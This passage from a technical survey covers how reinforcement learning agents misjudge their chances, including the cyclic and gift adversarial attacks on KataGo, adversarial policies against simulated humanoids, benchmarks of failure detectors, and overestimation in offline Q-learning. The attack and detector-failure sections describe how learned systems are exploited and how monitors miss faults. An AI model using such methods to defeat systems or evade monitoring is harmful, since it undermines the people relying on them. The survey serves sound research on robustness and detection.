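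The predicted error might also rise when a looped group is under attack, since that is an unresolved fight. But the target measures how much the network disagrees with the search, so it misses errors they share. Suppose the looped group is already lost, but the network and the search both put KataGo's chance of winning at 99% for the next twenty turns. The target is then close to zero, although the estimate is almost as wrong as it can be.

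The short horizon also limits how early a warning could come. If v is 0.99 and the search value will drop from 0.99 to 0.01 in k turns and stay there, the target is (0.98 × (5/6)ᵏ)². The target is 0.67 one turn before the drop, 0.16 five turns before, 0.025 at ten turns and 0.0007 at twenty. A perfect predictor of this target would give a clear warning only in the last few turns. In some games this would be early enough to save the loop.

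However, the predictor would have to learn the pattern, and it trains on the same self-play games as the value head, in which large loops in danger are very rare. It also uses the same internal features as the value head, so if those features do not distinguish a loop in danger from a safe group, neither output can.

KataGo introduced the method in June 2021, a year before the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, so that network probably had the predictor. The predictor's output on looped positions would be easy to record, for instance on the paired boards where changing one stone breaks the loop. KataGo's documentation reports no such test, and the published analyses of the attack examine the win probability instead.

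KataGo's search also corrects errors as it finds them. For each position in the search tree, it compares the network's value with the average value of the positions below it. It groups these gaps mainly by the last two moves and the 5-by-5 pattern of stones around the last one, then shifts other estimates in the same group by 35% of the average gap. If a tactic looks good to the network but deeper search in one branch shows that it fails, KataGo lowers its estimates for that tactic in other branches. This adds 30 to 60 Elo points in normal play. But it doesn't help if the network misjudges a loop in the same way throughout the tree, because the values being compared then agree.

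KataGo also explores more widely when the values it finds vary a lot, and concentrates on its preferred moves when they vary little. This makes sense when the values are accurate. But in a looped position where KataGo values every continuation at about 99%, the narrower search probably makes the one saving move harder to find.

### Other Go programs

Comparing KataGo's estimates with those of similar programs would not have helped either. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three independently trained programs with the same general design as KataGo, on looped positions, and all three misjudged them very badly. The members of an ensemble built from these programs would have given similar wrong estimates, as ensembles of reward models sometimes do.

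Match results, however, could suggest that the weakness was mostly peculiar to KataGo. Without any further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

But the adversary was at a disadvantage in these games, because it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. To win, it had to get the opponent to build a loop, then surround and capture the loop before the opponent happened to defend it. A program can escape by playing differently from KataGo at any of these stages, even if it misjudges the loop completely. Pelrine, who could adapt to the opponent, beat Leela Zero with the same strategy. Even a 3.5% win rate is remarkable for an adversary that loses to human novices, since the best human players almost never beat these programs.

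Partway through the adversary's training, it was consistently beating later KataGo networks that played without search, but its win rate against an early network was falling. A Go expert on the team studied the games and concluded that the early network probably judged the positions no better than the later ones did. It did make more defensive moves when it was far ahead. Many were unnecessary, but some happened to save the group.

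### Retraining on the attack

Retraining shows whether more data can make the value head reliable on loops, though it cannot warn anyone during a game. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the computation of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing loops.

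In a study revised in 2025, Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks and added two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second was the vision transformer described in the previous section. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table gives the computation used to train the adversary as a share of the computation used to train the program it attacked.

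| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
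| After nine rounds | cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the two attacks that beat its December predecessor. It still lost most of its games to a new adversary, which used a larger, more oblong loop.

In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The next adversary then usually found another loop that worked, either of a different size or with a different small group inside it. A human can defend against all of these variations in much the same way. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original network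 beat the final defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The researchers also took an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the final defended network. It found a cyclic attack on its own, and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had therefore made it harder to learn attacks that work when KataGo searches more, although the ninth-round adversary could still carry them out.

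In the table, only the vision transformer used less computation in training than its adversary did, because it trained for a relatively short time. The original adversary had never played against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits.

The gift attack exploits superko rather than loops. Superko forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a shape where it could normally capture one stone back. But the adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which makes it illegal. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

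KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. But the network's predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the superko rule for these positions. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralized from ordinary games, where the same shape is common and almost always harmless. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects this error more easily than a misjudged loop. Comparing predictions under different rules exposes the error without any measure of uncertainty, but someone has to suspect that particular rule first.

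In the interview, which Go Magic adapted from the podcast All Things Go, Wu said that the added training examples have taught KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Fights around a loop vary in how many liberties each side has, which liberties the groups share, how large the eyes are, whether there is a ko and how many groups are involved. There are too many combinations for training examples to cover, and KataGo still misjudges some of them, whereas a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

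### Uncertainty inside the search

The searches described so far pass values up the tree without any measure of how well founded they are. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added one. Their method attaches an epistemic uncertainty to each new position in the tree, carries it back towards the current position along with the value, and chooses moves by

q + βσ

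in place of the average value q, where σ is the average of the standard deviations that came back from the positions below. The usual exploration bonus stays. A positive β sends the search towards uncertain moves, which helps an agent explore. A negative β makes it avoid them.

The method averages the standard deviations because all the values come from the same network. If 100 positions each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.01. If they all contain the same error, averaging removes none of it and the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The method assumes this worst case, which suits KataGo's problem with loops. But it still depends on the uncertainty estimated for each position. If that estimate is low for positions with a looped group, the search will carry the low figure up the tree.

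Oren and colleagues tested the method on exploration. In one task, the agent had to write short programs in a language with a single instruction, and it found a correct program in far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero. In another, it had to cross a grid where only one path led to the reward. They suggest that a negative β could reduce overestimation, but their main experiments don't test a negative β or adversarial positions.

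*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) measures the uncertainty of positions in self-play Go games and starts additional games from the most uncertain ones, playing moves that the search had ranked second. This improved sample efficiency by 58.5% early in training on a 9-by-9 board and by 47.3% late in training on the full board. These gains are in learning speed, not resistance to an adversary. The method could help with loops only if it rated positions containing them as uncertain.

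*Exploration When Everything Looks New* (Vadocz, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, shows how hard it can be to get such a measure for a board game. It applied the search method of Oren and colleagues to Tak, a two-player strategy game. The first measure it tested was random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on positions the agent has seen. A large copying error is supposed to mean a position is new. In Tak, the error shrank at about the same pace for seen and unseen positions, and it depended more on the size of the input than on whether the agent had seen the position. Extensive tuning did not fix this.

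Vadocz then tried two ways of recording which positions the agent had seen. An exact record marked almost every position as new after a few moves, so it gave no guidance on where to explore. A looser record, which treated similar positions as the same, soon marked most early positions as seen, even though Vadocz had deliberately kept those positions out of the data. Neither record made the agent stronger, and the thesis did not test either one against an adversary.

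Both kinds of record would probably fail on KataGo's loops. An exact record would raise an alarm in nearly every game of Go, because most positions after the opening have never occurred before. A looser record could easily treat a closed loop and a broken one as the same position, since the two boards may differ by a single stone.

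## Detecting unfamiliar states in simulated robots and video games

Errors in an agent's value estimates are easier to measure in video games and simulated robots than in Go. Nobody knows the correct probability of winning from most Go positions, so researchers had to infer much of KataGo's error from the games it lost. In a video game or robot simulation, they can put the agent in a chosen state, let it continue, and compare the reward it collects with the value it predicted. Most studies instead test whether a detector flags that something has changed, without checking the agent's value estimates.

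### Value estimates in an altered video game

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did make this comparison, for the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns a reward for each line segment it covers for the first time, and loses on touching one of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which takes in the screen's pixels and outputs a Q-value for each action. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could edit the board before play, and calculated

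error = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here v̂(s) is the value the network predicts for state s, and v(s) is the return the agent then obtains with its own policy. If the network predicts 30 and the agent collects 10, the error is 20.

The researchers made small edits to the board. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else at a safe distance from the enemies. The agent could not have seen any of these boards in training. In other tests, it started partway through an ordinary game, after a human or another agent had been playing or after it had taken 10 or 20 random actions itself.

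On the normal board, the errors were small and spread about evenly around zero. In the altered and taken-over games, the agent always overestimated. Witty and colleagues plot the errors as a multiple of the reward collected and give no table of sizes, but the agent's behaviour shows how large they could be. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any segments. When that happened, its return was close to zero, so almost all of its estimate was error.

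The errors were largest where the agent collected the least reward, but dividing each error by the reward exaggerates this pattern. An overestimate of 5 becomes 0.1 if the agent collects 50 and 1 if it collects 5.

These boards were not much harder than the normal one. Agents trained on them from the start collected 77% of the normal reward on boards with segments filled in and 90% on boards with a random starting place. The original agent had trained online, which corrects overestimates only in states the agent visits, and its games always began the same way. When Witty and colleagues started each training game with 50 random actions, the agent later collected nearly twice as much reward on the edited boards and in games taken over from humans. Training longer on the normal game made the agent slightly worse at both.

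The researchers measured how far the network's last-layer features for each new state lay from those of its training states. This distance might have been useful for detecting the worst cases, since it was greatest for the edits that hurt the agent most, such as filled segments and a moved player. The researchers did not turn it into an alarm or count how often one would have gone off needlessly. They also point out that a network could fail in the opposite way, by giving nearly the same features to states that differ in something important, as the image classifier did with cats and dogs.

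### Opponents that barely play

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched for states that would harm an agent's performance, whereas the edits to Amidar were not chosen for that purpose. They trained an adversary against a fixed victim, as others later did with KataGo. The victims were simulated humanoids that had learned through self-play to run, kick or wrestle. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for only 20 million.

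In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it.

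To test whether seeing the adversary made the runner lose, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, compared with 47% without the mask. The adversary's body was just as much in the way of the masked runner, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

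The researchers then checked whether the victim's network was in an unusual state during these games. They recorded the activations of both hidden layers of its policy network, 128 numbers per time step, over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these activations, which describes them as a set of 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The model assigns new activations a low likelihood if they lie far from every cluster.

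Activations from games against the adversary had the lowest likelihood. Activations from games against an opponent that moved at random had only slightly higher likelihood, although random opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the adversary would probably go off for this harmless opponent too. In humanoid sumo, it might also go off for ordinary opponents that the model had not seen, because the likelihood was as low for them as for the random opponent.

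Unfamiliar input alone was therefore not enough to defeat most victims. The adversary had found particular unfamiliar inputs that made them fall. Gleave and colleagues applied the density model to the policy network and recorded no value estimates, so their results do not show whether the victims overrated their chances.

### Novel states and wrongly valued states

The random opponent puts the runner in a very unusual state, but the runner's value estimate can still be accurate. A runner that saw the opponent flailing about and predicted an easy win would be correct.

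A value estimate can also be wrong in a familiar state. Suppose the main engine of a simulated lunar lander fails during a normal descent. The lander's height, speed and tilt have all occurred thousands of times in training, so a detector that checks only the state finds nothing unusual. But the critic learned its value estimates with a working engine, so it might output 200 for a craft that is about to crash.

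A detector that also predicts the next state could catch this failure one step later, when the lander does not slow down as expected. It would not help if the engine worked but the critic was wrong. Similarly, an Amidar network that had never learned to track one enemy would overrate every state in which that enemy was about to strike, even though the board looked ordinary and every piece moved as usual. Researchers have to compare the predicted value with the actual return to find such an error.

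### The spread of Q-values

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off random weights instead of units. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they used the standard deviation of the Q-values as the uncertainty score. They multiplied gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force on the cart by factors between 0.1 and 10. They made similar changes to a swinging pendulum, and added noise, blur or pixelation to the video game Pong.

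In Cartpole with a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best of five trials reached an AUROC of 0.993, but its average was 0.883. DropConnect varied even more. At eight times normal gravity, its five trials ranged from 0.693 to 0.992, so a single good result is weak evidence of how well the method works. On the pendulum, no method averaged above 0.7, and the ensemble averaged about 0.6. Dropout's uncertainty often rose above the alarm threshold mid-episode on the normal pendulum, which would have caused false alarms. In Pong, the ensemble's best result was 0.910 for blurred images, but it reached only 0.634 for one level of pixelation.

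Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used only altered versions in which the agent failed. Without harmless changes in the test, a method that responds to every novelty does just as well as one that responds only to errors. The spread may have been high where the Q-values were wrong, but they did not check this by comparing the Q-values with returns.

### Prediction errors and correlated noise

Other detectors use a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A large prediction error suggests that something has changed. The best-known version, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), uses an ensemble of these models.

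In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued that this misses faults that persist over time. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, distorts every image in the same way, so one image still predicts the next quite well. To imitate such faults, they trained agents with random noise, then made the noise correlated over time partway through an episode, without making it stronger. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the actual state, not much better than guessing.

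Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then scores how easily a few random splits separate these statistics from those of normal episodes. With noisy observations in Cartpole, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93.

To decide when to raise an alarm, they added up the scores over time:

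Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the detector's score at step t, and Ā is its average score in normal episodes. If each score is only 0.1 above average, the sum still reaches 2 after 20 steps. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would cause an alarm. In the same Cartpole tests, where episodes lasted about 200 steps, DEXTER took an average of 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm, depending on the noise, while PEDM took 79 to 199.

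PEDM, however, did better than DEXTER on large, sudden changes, such as a strong outside force or a much heavier body. In Cartpole, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on these changes and raised the alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.71. But a detector with a high AUROC could still be slow. When the researchers severely rescaled the actions of a simulated arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 but took an average of 197 steps to raise the alarm.

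### Late alarms and false alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found the same problem when comparing eight detectors on a lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step record, leaving 334 steps to detect it, and a missed fault counted as a delay of 334 steps. The table shows averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
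|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent states | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The kernel density estimate measures how common a state is in the training data, and the autoencoder's error measures how badly it reconstructs that state. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. The ensemble here is made up of next-state predictors rather than critics.

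PEDM ranked first by AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal validation data. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also flag about 38% of normal steps, or roughly 127 in a stretch of 334.

Delayed sensor readings were among the hardest faults to detect. Each reading is a real state from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.697 with a false-alarm rate of 85%. A fault that affected the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine was even harder to detect, and the best AUROC was 0.636.

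For five of the nine faults, including the delayed readings, Mittag and colleagues altered the record after the flight, so the agent never acted on the altered readings and its return did not change. A detector therefore got credit for noticing changes that did not affect the agent's performance.

The study also found a flaw in how earlier work calculated AUROC. Scores often drift upwards even during a normal episode, so comparing the steps after a fault with the steps before it makes a detector look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight from the same starting conditions. With this method, the AUROC for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

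In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers extended the comparison to six environments and fifteen detectors, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Their new detector compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It had an AUROC of 0.958 and a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at 95% detection, which is still too high if each false alarm stops a robot. The first model alone did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so they recommend using only that. Averaging the scores over 20 steps helped more than comparing the two models, raising the AUROC by 0.040 at a medium fault strength.

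### Predicting robot failures

Detectors for physical robots usually try to predict whether the task will fail. Predicting failure is more like checking a value estimate than detecting novelty is, because failure means a low return. However, most of the robots in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations and have no critic whose errors could be measured.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed FIPER to avoid alarms in new situations that the robot can handle. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of actions is uncertain. It measures novelty with random network distillation, which failed in the board game Tak, but applies it to the robot's internal features instead of the raw input. To measure uncertainty, it samples many possible action sequences and calculates their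 entropy, which is low when they fall into a few clear groups. A robot that could grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right would have a high variance in its actions but a low entropy. FIPER sets both thresholds from a few successful runs and needs no examples of failure. In five simulated and real environments, it was more accurate and faster than the methods the researchers compared it with.

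Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but FIPER raises no alarm if a robot in an unfamiliar situation settles firmly on one wrong action. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for inconsistency between successive plans and separately has a vision-language model judge from video whether the task is progressing. The video check could catch this failure. Römer and colleagues object that such checks respond only once a mistake is visible, which may be too late to prevent it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring when alarms occur relative to the decisive event. For KataGo, that event would be its last chance to save the loop.

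Other detectors learn from examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on the internal features of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and tests it on tasks outside its training data. But *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that such detectors can warn late or not at all if their thresholds come only from familiar conditions and the scene or the wording of the instruction then changes. *DreamTest* (2026) shows a similar weakness in predicting which configurations of a simulated environment will make an agent fail. Its AUROC on one unfamiliar set was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method.

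Good results in simulation may also not carry over to a real robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector had a median AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00 in simulation, even when it had as few examples as were available for the physical robot. On two real tasks, it reached 0.70 and 0.60. The researchers attribute the gap to how little of each real failure they could record. An operator stopped the robot soon after something went wrong, so each recording had only about two seconds of failure.

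*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a feature inside these robots that resembles a value estimate. It rises as a task advances and stops rising when the robot enters an unfamiliar state. KataGo's win probability gave no such sign while KataGo was losing. But the detector that did best on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.935, needed labelled examples of unfamiliar states.

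### Comparing uncertainty with actual returns

The three detection benchmarks, by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues, do not measure value error. Nasvytis and colleagues come closest to measuring harm, because they graded their noise by how much it reduced the reward of an agent trained with it. Witty and colleagues measured value error but did not compare it with an uncertainty measure state by state.

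*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) compares the error in two critics' value estimates with how much the critics disagree, for an agent that learned a simulated puzzle task from a fixed dataset. The researchers took 128 held-out pairs of states and actions and mixed each action with a random one, in six steps from 0% to 100% random. They started 64 runs with each mixed action, let the agent continue with its own policy, and averaged the returns. They measured the error by comparing this average with the mean of the two critics' estimates.

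Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.943 across the six levels, which means the two rankings matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours. On average, the critics disagreed more as the actions became more random and their estimates got worse. But a correlation between six averages cannot show whether disagreement would reveal which of several equally unfamiliar actions the critics have overrated.

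## Q-values learned from a fixed dataset

An offline agent learns only from a record of past experience, but it still has to estimate the values of actions missing from it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019, first posted in 2018), and showed that they can make an agent fail even when the data are good enough for another agent to learn well.

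### Three datasets for one robot

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward without falling. They trained their agents with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which a policy network learns to output the action with the highest value according to the critic. In each test, one agent collected the data, and a second agent with new random weights learned from that data without acting.

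To produce the "final buffer" dataset, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, so that the data would cover many states and actions. The second agent then learned from the whole dataset. The "imitation" dataset contains a million steps taken by a fully trained expert. For "concurrent", both agents trained at the same time for a million steps. Only the first agent acted, with a little noise added to its actions, and both learned from a shared store of all its steps.

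To find the true value of the second agent's policy, the researchers ran it in simulation from each of 100 recorded state-action pairs and summed the discounted rewards.

The second agent did much worse than the first on all three datasets, and its value estimates were unstable or kept growing. The wide coverage of the final buffer did not prevent this. With the expert's data, the agent soon learned to choose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

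The concurrent test gave the most surprising result. The two agents used the same algorithm and trained on identical data, but only the first acted in the environment. Its value estimates stayed stable, while the second agent performed far worse in every trial. They differed because the data recorded the results of the first agent's choices. When the first agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it, and the poor result was added to the data. When the second agent's critic overrated some other action, the data might never include a result that corrected the error. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between two randomly initialized policies was enough to cause the gap.

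They graph the gap between estimated and actual returns. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) later gave numbers for the same robot and other datasets. In the worst case, an agent that used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard precaution, overestimated its return by 26 trillion on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would need a reward of about 260 billion at every step to earn that much.

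A fixed dataset does not always cause such errors. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions. It could do so because those actions covered most of what the agent could do.

### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes, the simplest of which is missing data. If the dataset contains no hard push from a certain posture, the critic's value for that push depends entirely on how the network generalizes from other pushes and postures.

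One example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Only a₁ in s₀ gives a reward, of 1. The best policy alternates between a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁, and the dataset contains just these two steps. A method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded examples of that action gets both recorded values right. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are about 50.3 for a₁ and 49.7 for a₀. But each action was recorded in only one state, so the method uses the same two values in both states. The agent therefore also chooses a₁ in s₁, where it gives no reward, even though every action in the dataset is optimal.

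Model bias arises when outcomes are random. Suppose a risky step succeeds half the time, but the dataset contains only two attempts and both succeeded. The agent then learns that the step always works. In a deterministic environment, recording each action once is enough to avoid this.

Training mismatch can occur even when the data are plentiful. Training minimizes the average error over the dataset, so if 99% of the data are steady hopping and 1% are stumbling, the critic may fit the stumbling badly. That matters if the new policy stumbles often. Giving the rare examples more weight can help, but not if the relevant actions are missing from the dataset.

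During training on a fixed dataset, only the actions in a Bellman target can be unfamiliar. Every next state comes from the dataset, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but the policy chooses the next action and may choose one that the dataset doesn't include for that state. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the agent starts to act.

Overrating an unfamiliar action can help an online agent by leading it to explore, but it doesn't help an offline agent, which can't explore.

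### How a half-percent error doubles an estimate

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever, and the discount factor is 0.99. The true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Now suppose that in every state the critic rates some unseen action 0.5% above the recorded one, although it is no better. The policy picks the unseen action, so the Bellman target for the recorded action uses the inflated value:

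Q = 1 + 0.99 × 1.005 × Q

If the estimate starts at the correct value of 100, a half-percent error raises it only to about 100.5 in the first update. But the next target is based on this higher estimate, and the same percentage error recurs at each step, so the estimate keeps rising until it settles near 198, almost twice the correct value.

Training error gives no warning of this. Once the estimate reaches 198, it agrees exactly with its target, so the critic looks perfectly trained.

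With a discount factor γ and a relative error ε, the estimate settles at

Q = 1 / (1 − γ(1 + ε))

as long as γ(1 + ε) is below 1. For a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is an error of about 1.01%. At 1%, the estimate settles at 10,000. At 2%, it never settles, and passes 3 million after a thousand updates. A shorter horizon is much safer. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.5% raises the value by less than 5%, and the estimate diverges only if the error exceeds about 11%.

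The estimate diverges because the error is a percentage of the value and grows with it. If the critic instead overestimated the unseen action's value by a fixed 0.5 points, the estimate would settle at 149.5, which is finite but still badly wrong.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the error grows in real networks. Changing a network's output for one input also changes its outputs for others. In one small network, changing the output at a point near the centre of the input range changed the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. If an update raises the value of a recorded action by 1 and the value of the unseen next action by more than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, the target rises more than the estimate and the gap between them widens. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.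 For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1.01, as in the example above.

They turned this condition into a number that can be calculated during training and is positive when the values are going to diverge. In tests with different discount factors, it was positive in the runs whose estimates later passed a million. In another run, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the network would break down at step 605, and it did. The number gives advance warning only of divergence, so an estimate that settles at 198 instead of 100 would not trigger it. The theory also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most practical agents use to calculate their targets.

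The conditions for divergence were known long before deep offline learning. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a 1997 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy and the three conditions that Sutton and Barto later listed: approximating values with a function such as a neural network, bootstrapping, and learning about one policy from another policy's data. An offline agent with a neural critic usually meets all three.

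### Restricting the agent to familiar actions

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose is to consider only actions like those in the data. When the number of states and actions is small, this changes only the maximum in the Bellman target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in state s′

In a deterministic environment, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions provably finds the best policy that uses only those actions. If the dataset consists of complete episodes, that policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data.

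A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the agent needs a way to judge which actions are familiar. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative network G to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, G proposes ten candidates, a second network ξ adjusts each of them by a small amount, and the critic picks the best:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, where a₁, …, a₁₀ come from G(s)

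The agent imitates the data when it has one candidate action and no adjustment, and it does ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ also uses two critics and gives the lower estimate three-quarters of the weight, but its main protection does not depend on the two critics disagreeing.

BCQ kept its value estimates stable on all three Hopper datasets and matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. It also did much better than a deliberately poor demonstrator that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to the rest. Allowing larger adjustments on the expert data lowered performance and made the estimates less stable, which supports the researchers' explanation.

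BCQ rules out any good action that is too different from the recorded ones. It also relies on its generator, G, to propose familiar actions. If half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, a generator that averages them would propose driving straight into it. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize the type of generator used in BCQ for this averaging and instead use diffusion models, which can represent several separate groups of actions.

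*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic idea. An imitating policy proposes actions, and a separately trained critic only ranks them. Even a plain Q-learning critic, with no protection against overestimation, performs well in this role. Its values can be useful even if they are all too high, as long as they put the familiar candidates in the right order.

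### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, places no direct restriction on the policy. It adds a penalty to the critic's training instead. For each recorded state and action, the critic minimizes

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

The sum runs over all possible actions a′, a is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state. If there are two actions, and the critic gives the recorded one 10 and the unseen one 12, the bracket is about 2.13, and training pushes the unseen value down and the recorded value up. If the unseen value were 5, the bracket would be only 0.007 and the penalty would have almost no effect. The last term keeps the recorded action's value near its Bellman target, so the penalty mostly lowers high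 estimates for unseen actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the recorded actions' values as "anchored".

Kumar and colleagues proved that a closely related penalty, with a large enough weight α, keeps a policy's estimated value at or below its true value in every recorded state. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action may still be too high. The proof also assumes that every action had some chance of appearing in the data, and it does not cover deep networks in general.

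They checked the result in practice by comparing estimated and actual returns on three Hopper datasets. The table shows the average error, where positive numbers are overestimates. BEAR is an earlier method that, like BCQ, keeps the policy close to the data.

| Dataset | Lower of two critics | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | +26 trillion | +4.3 | −7.5 |
| hopper-mixed | +15 million | +1,399 | −10.9 |
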